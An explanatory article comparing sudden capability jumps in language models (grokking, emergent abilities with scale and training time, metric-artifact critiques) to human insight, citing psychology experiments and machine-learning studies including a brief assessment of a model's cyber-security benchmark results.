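# Abrupt capability jumps in AI models as analogues of human insight

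## What is being compared: human insight, model size and training time

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes gain an ability abruptly. A larger model can do something that a smaller one cannot do at all, or a single model fails at a task for most of its training and then succeeds within a short stretch. Psychologists have long studied a similar-looking event in people, which they call insight. It is a sudden shift, often after being stuck, to a new way of seeing a problem that makes it solvable. Some researchers treat the jumps in models as a counterpart of human insight. Others attribute them to how people score models, to component skills that had been growing all along, or to chance differences between training runs.

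A puzzle about gears gives a human example. People see a picture of a row of interlocking gears and have to predict which way the last one will turn if the first turns clockwise. They often begin by following the motion gear by gear. Many then notice that neighbours turn in opposite directions and simply go "clockwise, anticlockwise" down the row. After a number of such puzzles, some suddenly see that they only need to count the gears. *Context congruence*, an experiment on how people pass strategies to one another, explains that the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even.

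In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours wrap around at 12. The network trained on half of all the equations, with a meaningless symbol standing for each number. It got nearly all of those equations right in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, which it had never seen, its accuracy stayed close to chance for roughly 100,000 steps, then climbed until it was almost perfect near a million steps. Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to this pattern, in which test performance rises long after training performance is perfect. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says the model "seems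 to experience an 'aha moment'".

### What marks an insight in people

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) name three signs of insight that experimenters can measure in behaviour. Performance improves suddenly. The improvement follows a delay that varies from person to person, and no outside cue triggers it. It happens in only some people, while the rest improve gradually or not at all.

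Their own experiment had all of these. Ninety-nine people pressed one of two keys to show which way a cloud of coloured dots was moving. On the noisiest trials they did only a little better than guessing. Partway through, without any announcement, the colour of the dots began to indicate the right answer. Afterwards, 57 of the 99 said they had used the colour. Late in the experiment, those people were right on 91.4% of the noisiest trials, compared with 68.7% for the others.

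To test for suddenness, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy and measured how steep it was at its midpoint. They compared this with the steepest curve from a control group of 20 people for whom the colour never became useful. By that standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, often within a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds. Of these 49, 39 also reported using the colour and ten did not. Another 18 people reported using the colour, but their curves were not steep enough to count as sudden.

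It is less clear whether being stuck belongs on the list. The people watching the dots had a strategy that worked fairly well, and nobody told them to look for a better one. The same is true of the gear puzzle, and some psychologists don't count it as an insight task for that reason. Vásquez-Pinto, Morales-Bader and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinearity of pupil diameter fluctuations in an insight task*, call it a "pseudo-insight" task because people can solve the puzzles from the beginning and never reach an impasse, the point at which everything they can think of has failed.

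They prefer a puzzle with eight coins. The solver may move only two of them, and at the end every coin must touch exactly three others. Most people slide the coins around on the table and make no progress, because the solution requires stacking coins. The rules allow stacking, but people assume the coins must stay flat on the table. In the study, 24 of 67 children found the solution.

The coins illustrate an idea that goes back to the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century. They held that insight comes from restructuring, which is a change in how the learner represents the problem. A person who slides flat coins faster and more cleverly has improved without restructuring, because they still represent the problem in the same way.

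Psychologists disagree about whether restructuring is part of the definition of insight. In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book on insight, Schooler, Fallshore and Fiore (1996) reported that one contributor made restructuring the sole criterion, while two others considered the "Aha!" feeling essential and restructuring common but optional. The chapter proposed defining insight as an event, the sudden passage from an impasse to a solution, and leaving its explanation open. It compared insight to an explosion, which can have many different causes and which people recognise by the blast, without first having a theory of the chemistry.

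How insight is defined affects what evidence is needed to show it in a machine. A sufficiently steep curve of test scores is strong evidence of insight if insight is an event. But if insight is restructuring, test scores alone can't settle the question, and researchers have to look inside the network.

### How a language model learns

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that start out random.

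Training adjusts those numbers. The model makes a prediction on a piece of real text, and the training program computes the loss, the error that training reduces. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token).

The loss is about 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that does. This is called gradient descent, and each round is a step. Programmers write the learning procedure but do not program in abilities such as adding or translating. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that people find out what a new model can do only by testing it after training.

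Most current language models are transformers, and the part of a transformer most relevant here is the attention head, which selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Suppose the input is a list of numbers followed by the same list without its last item. One head can record which token came just before each position, and another can find the matching place in the first list and copy the number that followed. Together, the two heads allow the model to complete the second list.

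Researchers often use Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to study how capabilities form during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each training run lasts 143,000 steps and produces 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each size comes in ten versions with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters. Researchers can therefore give the same test to one model at many points in training, to models of different sizes, and to models of the same size with different seeds.

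The loss averages over everything in the text, so it can fall smoothly even while a particular ability gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports an example in Pythia models, which had to choose between two names in sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to", where the right continuation is Anna. The models start near chance (50%), then get worse than chance, and later become almost perfect. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Around the same period, from step 1,000 to step 10,000, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, which means the typical probability it gave the right token rose from about one in 42 to one in 15.

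### Three places where a curve can jump

People speak of sudden abilities in connection with three different kinds of graph.

On one kind of graph, the horizontal axis is scale, meaning the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters, data or computation. Under the best-known definition of emergence, from 2022, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on such a graph is a separate model, so the curve doesn't show any single model moving from failure to success. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) connects these breakthroughs to differences between random seeds, which is a reason for caution about reading the curve as the progress of one learner.

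Other graphs plot checkpoints of one model against training time, so a jump shows that model changing from one state to another. Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models the repeated list of numbers and recorded the probability of the correct last token. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay accompanying the paper, describes one run of the 410-million-parameter model in which that probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval.

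The last kind occurs within a single answer. The model's parameters stay fixed while the text or image it is producing changes. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes produce phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and change course, and developers have called these "Aha!" moments. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million written-out chains of reasoning on crossword clues, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% of the chains contained a change of strategy, and these changes seldom improved accuracy. This counts against treating the word "wait" as a sign of insight. The result may not apply to the strongest systems, because the models tested had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

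Working on the coin problem resembles a model producing a single answer, while improving over a series of gear problems is closer to training. Research on human insight covers both, so anyone comparing it with machines has to specify which one they mean.

### The proposed match, and four questions about it

In the analogy with training, the impasse corresponds to the plateau, a stretch in which measured performance hardly changes. The flash of insight corresponds to the jump, and restructuring to a new internal mechanism, such as the pair of attention heads that together copy from an earlier list.

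The other behavioural marks of insight have counterparts too. Baherwani and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed learned the repeated list at widely different times, which looks a lot like the variable delay in human insight. Some of the smaller models never learned the list, which resembles insight coming to only some people, but all ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

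*TACIT* (2026) draws the same kind of parallel for a single answer, using a model that gradually transforms an unsolved maze into a solved one. No part of the path appeared during the first 68% of the process, and then nearly all of it appeared within 2%. *TACIT* compares the period without a path to impasse and the sharp transition to the "aha" moment. It also found that the path appeared at the same point in the process for every maze tested, and takes this regularity as support for calling the change a phase transition, an abrupt change in the overall state of a system while an underlying quantity changes smoothly. The regularity weakens the comparison with human insight, however, because people's delays vary.

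The analogy can hold in one respect and fail in another. It raises four separate questions: is the change in behaviour abrupt, does it occur in one learner, does the learner's internal organisation change, and does that internal change cause the new behaviour?

How abrupt a jump looks depends on how time is plotted and what is measured. The grokking curve looks abrupt because Power and colleagues plotted training steps on a logarithmic axis. The rise from the first signs of generalisation to near-perfect accuracy took several hundred thousand steps, far more than the plateau before it. The jump in Pythia is sharper, since it happens between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the training run. It is also a jump in a probability, so a pass/fail threshold did not create it. However, it was measured on a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because the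 jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts, so averaging would blur it, but they report that their findings also hold with many prompts.

It is easy to tell from a graph of training time whether a single learner makes the change, but much harder from a graph of model sizes. A sharp difference between two finished models could result from a sudden change during each model's training, gradual improvement in both, or a lucky random seed.

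Whether a model changes abruptly on the inside needs separate evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that an ability may appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. In grokking, the survey's example, the part of the network that generalises grows during the plateau, when test scores barely change.

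A reorganisation inside a model may not cause a new behaviour, even if the two appear at exactly the same time. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene, for instance by putting the later attention pattern into the earlier model and checking whether the ability appears. The analogy with human insight depends on this experiment if insight is defined as restructuring, but not under the explosion definition.

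## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

The best-known evidence for sudden abilities comes from comparing fully trained models of different sizes. OpenAI trained eight versions of its language model GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how each did at arithmetic. Each model was given 50 solved examples and then a new question, such as "What is 556 plus 497?"

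| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

On three-digit sums, the six smallest models got fewer than one answer in a hundred right, and the largest got four in five. There was no reason to expect the largest model's score from the other six results alone.

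Memorised answers don't explain the high score. A search of the training text found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. However, it had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that it scored 25.5% with four-digit numbers and 9.3% with five-digit numbers.

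The largest model, in the last row of the table, has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, while every other step in the series is less than threefold. There is no model in between, so we can't tell how sharply three-digit addition improved within that gap. Two-digit addition is better evidence of a sharp rise, because the score went from 11.9% to 55.5% when the model only doubled in size.

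### Why the 2022 definition joins sharpness to unpredictability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected this case and dozens of others in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one found only in larger models, and looked for curves in which scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above it. They mostly measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

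They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The loss on ordinary text falls so regularly with scale that a simple formula, known as a scaling law, fits it over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. But this method fails for three-digit addition, because extending a flat line of near-zero scores gives another near-zero score, far below what the larger model actually scores.

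A sudden jump in ability would still be easy to predict if researchers knew the threshold at which it happens. Critics have mostly disputed the suddenness, by showing that some jumps smooth out when the scoring changes. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that this work doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense.

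Jason Wei gives two further reasons for caring about these abilities in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Developers did not deliberately build them in, since they trained the models only to predict the next word. A finished model may also have abilities that nobody has noticed, because nobody has tested every possible task.

### Two more cases from 2022

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25%. Wei and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two families of models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla. In all three, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Neither Gopher nor Chinchilla had a version between 7 billion parameters and its largest, so the jump again spans a wide gap in size.

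The Word in Context test better illustrates how unpredictable these jumps are. The model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. Scores stayed flat as GPT-3 grew, and the largest version got 49.4%, about chance. Its developers suspected the cause was that GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and conjectured that a large model that reads in both directions might do better at such tasks. Google's later model PaLM also reads in one direction, but its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong about what their model lacked.

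Some techniques for using models also worked only above a certain size. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues reported that this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

### Measuring a breakthrough

Whether a curve "jumps" is partly a matter of taste, so BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, put numbers on it. Zhao and colleagues use the same two measures. Both begin with the scores in order of model size and take the total change, which is the best score minus the worst. The total change counts as negative if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. Both then divide it by a typical step from one size to the next:

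linearity = total change ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = total change ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

One huge step raises the mean greatly but barely affects the median, so a curve with a single jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 and the median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. Linearity is about 2.1. If the scores rose from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would be 3.

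The formula gives a breakthroughness of about 33 for two-digit addition and 321 for three-digit addition when applied to the table of GPT-3 scores. An even rise across eight models would give 7. The tenfold difference comes mostly from the small models, whose three-digit scores differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. Those differences may be little more than noise, and dividing by such small numbers produces a very large result. The measure also doesn't account for the size gaps between models, so the jump from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts the same as any other step.

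Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off either. Critics of emergence have required a score above 100, whereas Berti and colleagues think scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify, which would include two-digit addition. In BIG-bench, a test about the periodic table scored high on breakthroughness, yet Wei and colleagues, who sorted the tests by hand, listed it among those that improve smoothly.

### Phase transitions and an older meaning of emergence

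Wei and colleagues called the change from guessing to competence a phase transition, of which freezing water is the standard example. The comparison is attractive because measurements of water a few degrees above freezing show little sign of ice, just as the small models showed little sign of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues traced their general idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that nobody can extrapolate the behavior of large collections of particles from that of a few.

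Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that Anderson's idea has little to do with sudden jumps. In the older sense of emergence, a whole has properties that its parts lack, and scientists can use those properties to predict its behavior without tracking the parts. For example, a single water molecule has no pressure, but an engineer can use pressure and other bulk properties of water to predict how it will flow. Krakauer and colleagues call this simplification coarse-graining, and it doesn't have to appear abruptly.

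They also doubt the comparison with freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of human writing, or both. Training a model on more text also adds knowledge to it, which cooling does not do to water. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb much of their complexity from their surroundings. Language models are knowledge-in systems, so a new behaviour may simply have come from their training.

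Krakauer and colleagues' best argument that a jump in performance does not establish emergence is the example of an unfinished computer program. The program may do nothing useful until someone writes its final loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would say that a new level of organisation had emerged. Emergence in this older sense, as a new level of organisation, can also occur without a jump. Researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence, although they say there is only weak evidence that the network relied on the representation.

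The two senses of emergence correspond fairly closely to the two definitions of insight. Emergence in the 2022 sense is an event visible in a graph of scores, like insight under the explosion definition. The older sense is closer to restructuring, since it requires a new organisation inside the system. Berti and colleagues adopt this stricter standard and report that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it.

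### What became of the thresholds

*Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) presented a score of 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as a success for chain-of-thought prompting in a large model. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

Abilities have also begun to appear in smaller models. Zhao and colleagues experimented with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters whose original versions already beat guessing on MMLU, a test on which 10-billion-parameter models did no better than guessing in 2022. They also trained small transformers from scratch to add, and some could add 40-digit numbers, though only with position markers and with the answer written backwards.

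Wei and colleagues had expected something like this and never claimed that an ability requires a fixed number of parameters. They pointed out that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tests where two models more than twice its size had not, perhaps because it had better training data. The comparison with freezing is therefore looser, because the threshold for an ability depends on how developers train the model, while pure water at a given pressure always freezes at the same temperature.

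### Claude Mythos and software flaws

A recent case in computer security is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and described as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately, using all the public evidence its researchers could find.

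On an index of about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an early checkpoint of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. In one simulated network attack, Mythos completed the whole sequence in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

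Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but the organisations also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

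Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, likewise called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute found continued improvement on single hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

This jump differs slightly from those of 2022 because the horizontal axis is time. A model can score above the trend over time simply by being much bigger than the one before. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed. He thinks the real change was that developers could increase size again. On this reading, Mythos resembles the last row of the GPT-3 table, where an unusually large increase in scale accompanied an unusually large gain.

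### A curve without a mechanism

Wei and colleagues admitted that they had "few compelling explanations" for these abilities. They offered some intuitions but did not test them. A problem that takes a certain number of steps in sequence might need a network with about that many layers, and answering questions about facts might require enough parameters to store them.

They compared the subject labels of the BIG-bench tests to see which kinds of task jump, and found no clear trend. To their surprise, arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and logical reasoning did not have an especially high one. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly, while a variant called modified arithmetic improved abruptly.

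The strongest case for sudden abilities is that some were missing from every small model tested but present in a large one, and that their appearance could not be predicted from the small models' scores. We would expect this pattern if larger networks organise a task in a new way, but also if they only add the last missing piece, like the final loop of a program, or if the largest model had a lucky random seed.

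## The argument that the jumps come from the measure

When a model adds two three-digit numbers and gets two of the three digits in the answer right, it scores zero under the usual marking scheme. Most people would mark a sum this way, but it affects the shape of the performance curve. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford, argued that many of the jumps reported in 2022 came from marking schemes like this one, and that the models had been improving steadily.

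Others had already suspected that the jumps came from the measure. Berti and colleagues report that BIG-bench contributors saw some jumps disappear when they gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on a task generally improved smoothly where accuracy seemed to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the suspicion as a formula and tested its predictions.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

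The derivation starts from the loss per token and assumes that it falls smoothly as models get bigger. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The argument doesn't depend on this exact form, only on a smooth decline. Because the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token,

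p = e^(−loss)

and so p rises smoothly too. Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the marker accepts it only if every token is right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others,

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Probability that a token is right (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
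|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The model's exact-match score stays near zero as its per-token accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but a slightly smaller gain in accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the score from 12% to 82%.

The last column is the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's only mistakes are wrong tokens, the average distance is L × (1 − p), so its plot against p is a straight line instead of a curve that bends. Each ten-point increase in per-token accuracy removes two errors on average, whether the model is weak or strong.

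Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For example, a model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong together. Clustered errors like these weaken the effect. If the tokens of an answer were always all right or all wrong, exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy p, and the measure would add no bend to the curve.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that if a test only records whether a quantity has passed a threshold, its result can flip from 0 to 1 even when the quantity grows in arbitrarily small steps. It also estimates how much an all-or-nothing rule delays success. If the error on each part of an answer shrinks as scale to the power −a, an answer with k parts needs about k^(1/a) times the scale that a single part needs. For example, if quadrupling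 the scale halves the error (a = 0.5), a 20-part answer needs about 400 times the scale.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' power-law formula, this delay is the only effect of raising p to the power L when model size is on a logarithmic axis, as it usually is. The curve shifts to the right but doesn't get steeper. The single-token curve has an equally steep stretch at smaller sizes, so a plot of the available models may show the flat top of that curve and the steep middle of the exact-match curve.

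### Success too rare for a small test to detect

At p = 0.70, the model in the table gets a whole answer right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero more than nine times out of ten. A model with half or twice that success rate would also usually score zero, so gradual improvement would look like a flat line.

A test of n questions can't show any success rate between zero and 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a lack of resolution. They add that researchers usually have few large models to plot, which leaves the steepest part of the curve without any points on it. The GPT-3 family, for example, has no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

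### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways. One test used arithmetic and the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but when the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. They then generated many more questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes gave a completely correct answer, and did so more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as p^L predicts.

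Rescoring the same answers is a clean test of the measure's effect, because the models don't change. But Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 less than the correct sum of 9724. They also point out that the plot of the larger test uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks mild. The smooth curves are also based on only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, so they can't show how sudden the change was within that gap.

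"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveys published BIG-bench results to see which measures the jumps appeared under. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures, at most five ever gave a breakthroughness score above the paper's cut-off of 100. In Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, the BIG-bench entries involved only four measures, and more than 92% of those entries used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

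The 92% would mean little if those two measures also made up 92% of all BIG-bench scores. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, so a real jump could have appeared under the other measures too. They also warn that some curves will look like jumps by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about ten families of models produce tens of thousands of curves to look through.

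They could rescore only one of the other families, Google's LaMDA, because only its outputs were public. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth.

In their last test, they created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. They did the same with transformers that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of cases in which a network got three characters in a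 row right rose abruptly.

The image experiments show that a measure can produce a jump even when the model's ability doesn't change abruptly. They can't establish that this happened with language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it did in every case. The researchers write that language models may well have emergent abilities, but that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

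### Checking the formula against GPT-3's original scores

OpenAI's own arithmetic results allow a further check because they include the 13-billion-parameter model, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not use. On two-digit addition, the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 8.9%, 11.9% and 55.5%. The answers have at most three digits, so if L is 3 and the score is p^L, the probability p of getting a single digit right is about 0.45, 0.49 and 0.82.

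So the probability for a single digit jumps as well. Giving credit for each digit makes the rise between the last two models smaller, from 49% to 82% instead of from 12% to 56%, but progress still isn't steady. The results don't fit the power law either. It implies that −ln(accuracy) shrinks by the same proportion whenever the model grows by the same factor, whatever the value of L. But it shrank by 12% when the model grew by a factor of two and a half, and then by 72% when the model roughly doubled in size.

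This is a rough calculation, with one model per size. If the small models got a few answers right by chance, the early part of the curve would be flatter. The way a model produces answers could also matter, because if the software always prints the most probable digit, a slight change in probability can turn a wrong digit into a right one. Still, all-or-nothing marking seems to explain only part of the rise in the best-documented case.

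### Measuring success rates of one in 100,000

Schaeffer and colleagues' point about resolution has held up better. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method for measuring very low success rates. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it passes once or twice, or until it reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of passes divided by attempts.

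Hu and colleagues trained their own models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. One task, Emoji Movie, was to name a film from a string of emojis. Researchers often cite it as an emergent ability. Small models score zero in ordinary testing, but repeated sampling showed that they succeeded at tiny rates that grew steadily with size. Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the 2.4-billion-parameter model would score. They predicted 5.99% on a set of programming problems, which matched the model's score, and 0.31% on Emoji Movie, where it scored 0.26%.

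This largely answers the complaint that nobody could have foreseen these abilities. For Emoji Movie, the small models did contain the information needed for a forecast, but the test used too few attempts to reveal it. The method works only where guessing scores essentially zero, so it can't be used on multiple-choice exams. Hu and colleagues also did not try it on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

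Even with this method, some tasks did not improve as predicted. Hu and colleagues' forecasts use a formula of the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues', in which log(−log(success rate)) is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples. Five improved faster and faster compared with that line, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable measurements. The finding rests on only 20 questions per task, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

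They also proved that multiplication can't explain it. If every step of an answer improves according to its own power law, progress on the whole answer slows down relative to the line, because the most difficult step increasingly holds it back. The proof works for tokens as well as for steps of reasoning, which makes it relevant to two-digit addition, where progress sped up. (A product of separate skills, as distinct from tokens, needn't obey the proof if the skills themselves arrive abruptly.)

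Hu and colleagues guess that a large model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. A formula that assumes two circuits fits the accelerating curves well. They admit that they tested this only superficially, by fitting curves and not by looking for the circuits. If they are right, the curves accelerate because larger models do the task differently, which is much closer to restructuring than anything in the p^L formula.

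Hu and colleagues also disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about changing the measure. Someone who wants a working program cares whether it passes its tests, and a smoother measure doesn't explain why the pass rate suddenly rose.

### Multiple-choice exams and the level of guessing

The p^L formula doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, since the answer is usually a single letter. For these questions, the critique relies on pass/fail scoring. But a test score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if different questions flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. For the score to jump, many questions have to flip at around the same size, and pass/fail scoring doesn't explain why they would.

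In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve sets of questions throughout training. Two of the sets, RACE and MMLU, consist of multiple-choice exam questions, with solved examples in the prompt and the same kind of scoring. The models improved from the start on RACE, which tests reading comprehension, but on MMLU they stayed at the guessing level of 25% for a long time before they began to improve. The measure can't explain this difference, because both sets were scored in the same way. Du and colleagues suspect that it comes from the difficulty of the questions.

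Du and colleagues plotted the scores against the loss on the training text instead of against model size. Models of all three sizes then fell on the same curve, and MMLU scores began to rise when the loss dropped to about 2.2, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in nine. Scores on a Chinese exam and two sets of math word problems began to rise at about the same loss. They therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss but present in models with a lower loss.

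Du and colleagues responded to Schaeffer and colleagues by rescoring MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before then, as the critics would expect, but Du and colleagues showed that this improvement doesn't require any knowledge.

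A model that answers A to every four-option question with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better) if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. A model that gives every option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. A model that moves gradually from the first habit to the second will have a smoothly improving Brier score without having learned to answer any of the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows any skill. Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model had done better than guessing, although they had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise describes the dispute as having moved from whether a measure is continuous to what counts as the baseline for the task.

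In Du and colleagues' results, scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The threshold of 2.2 also holds only for their mixture of training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Even so, the p^L formula doesn't account for a long stretch of scores at the level of guessing followed by real improvement under a continuous measure.

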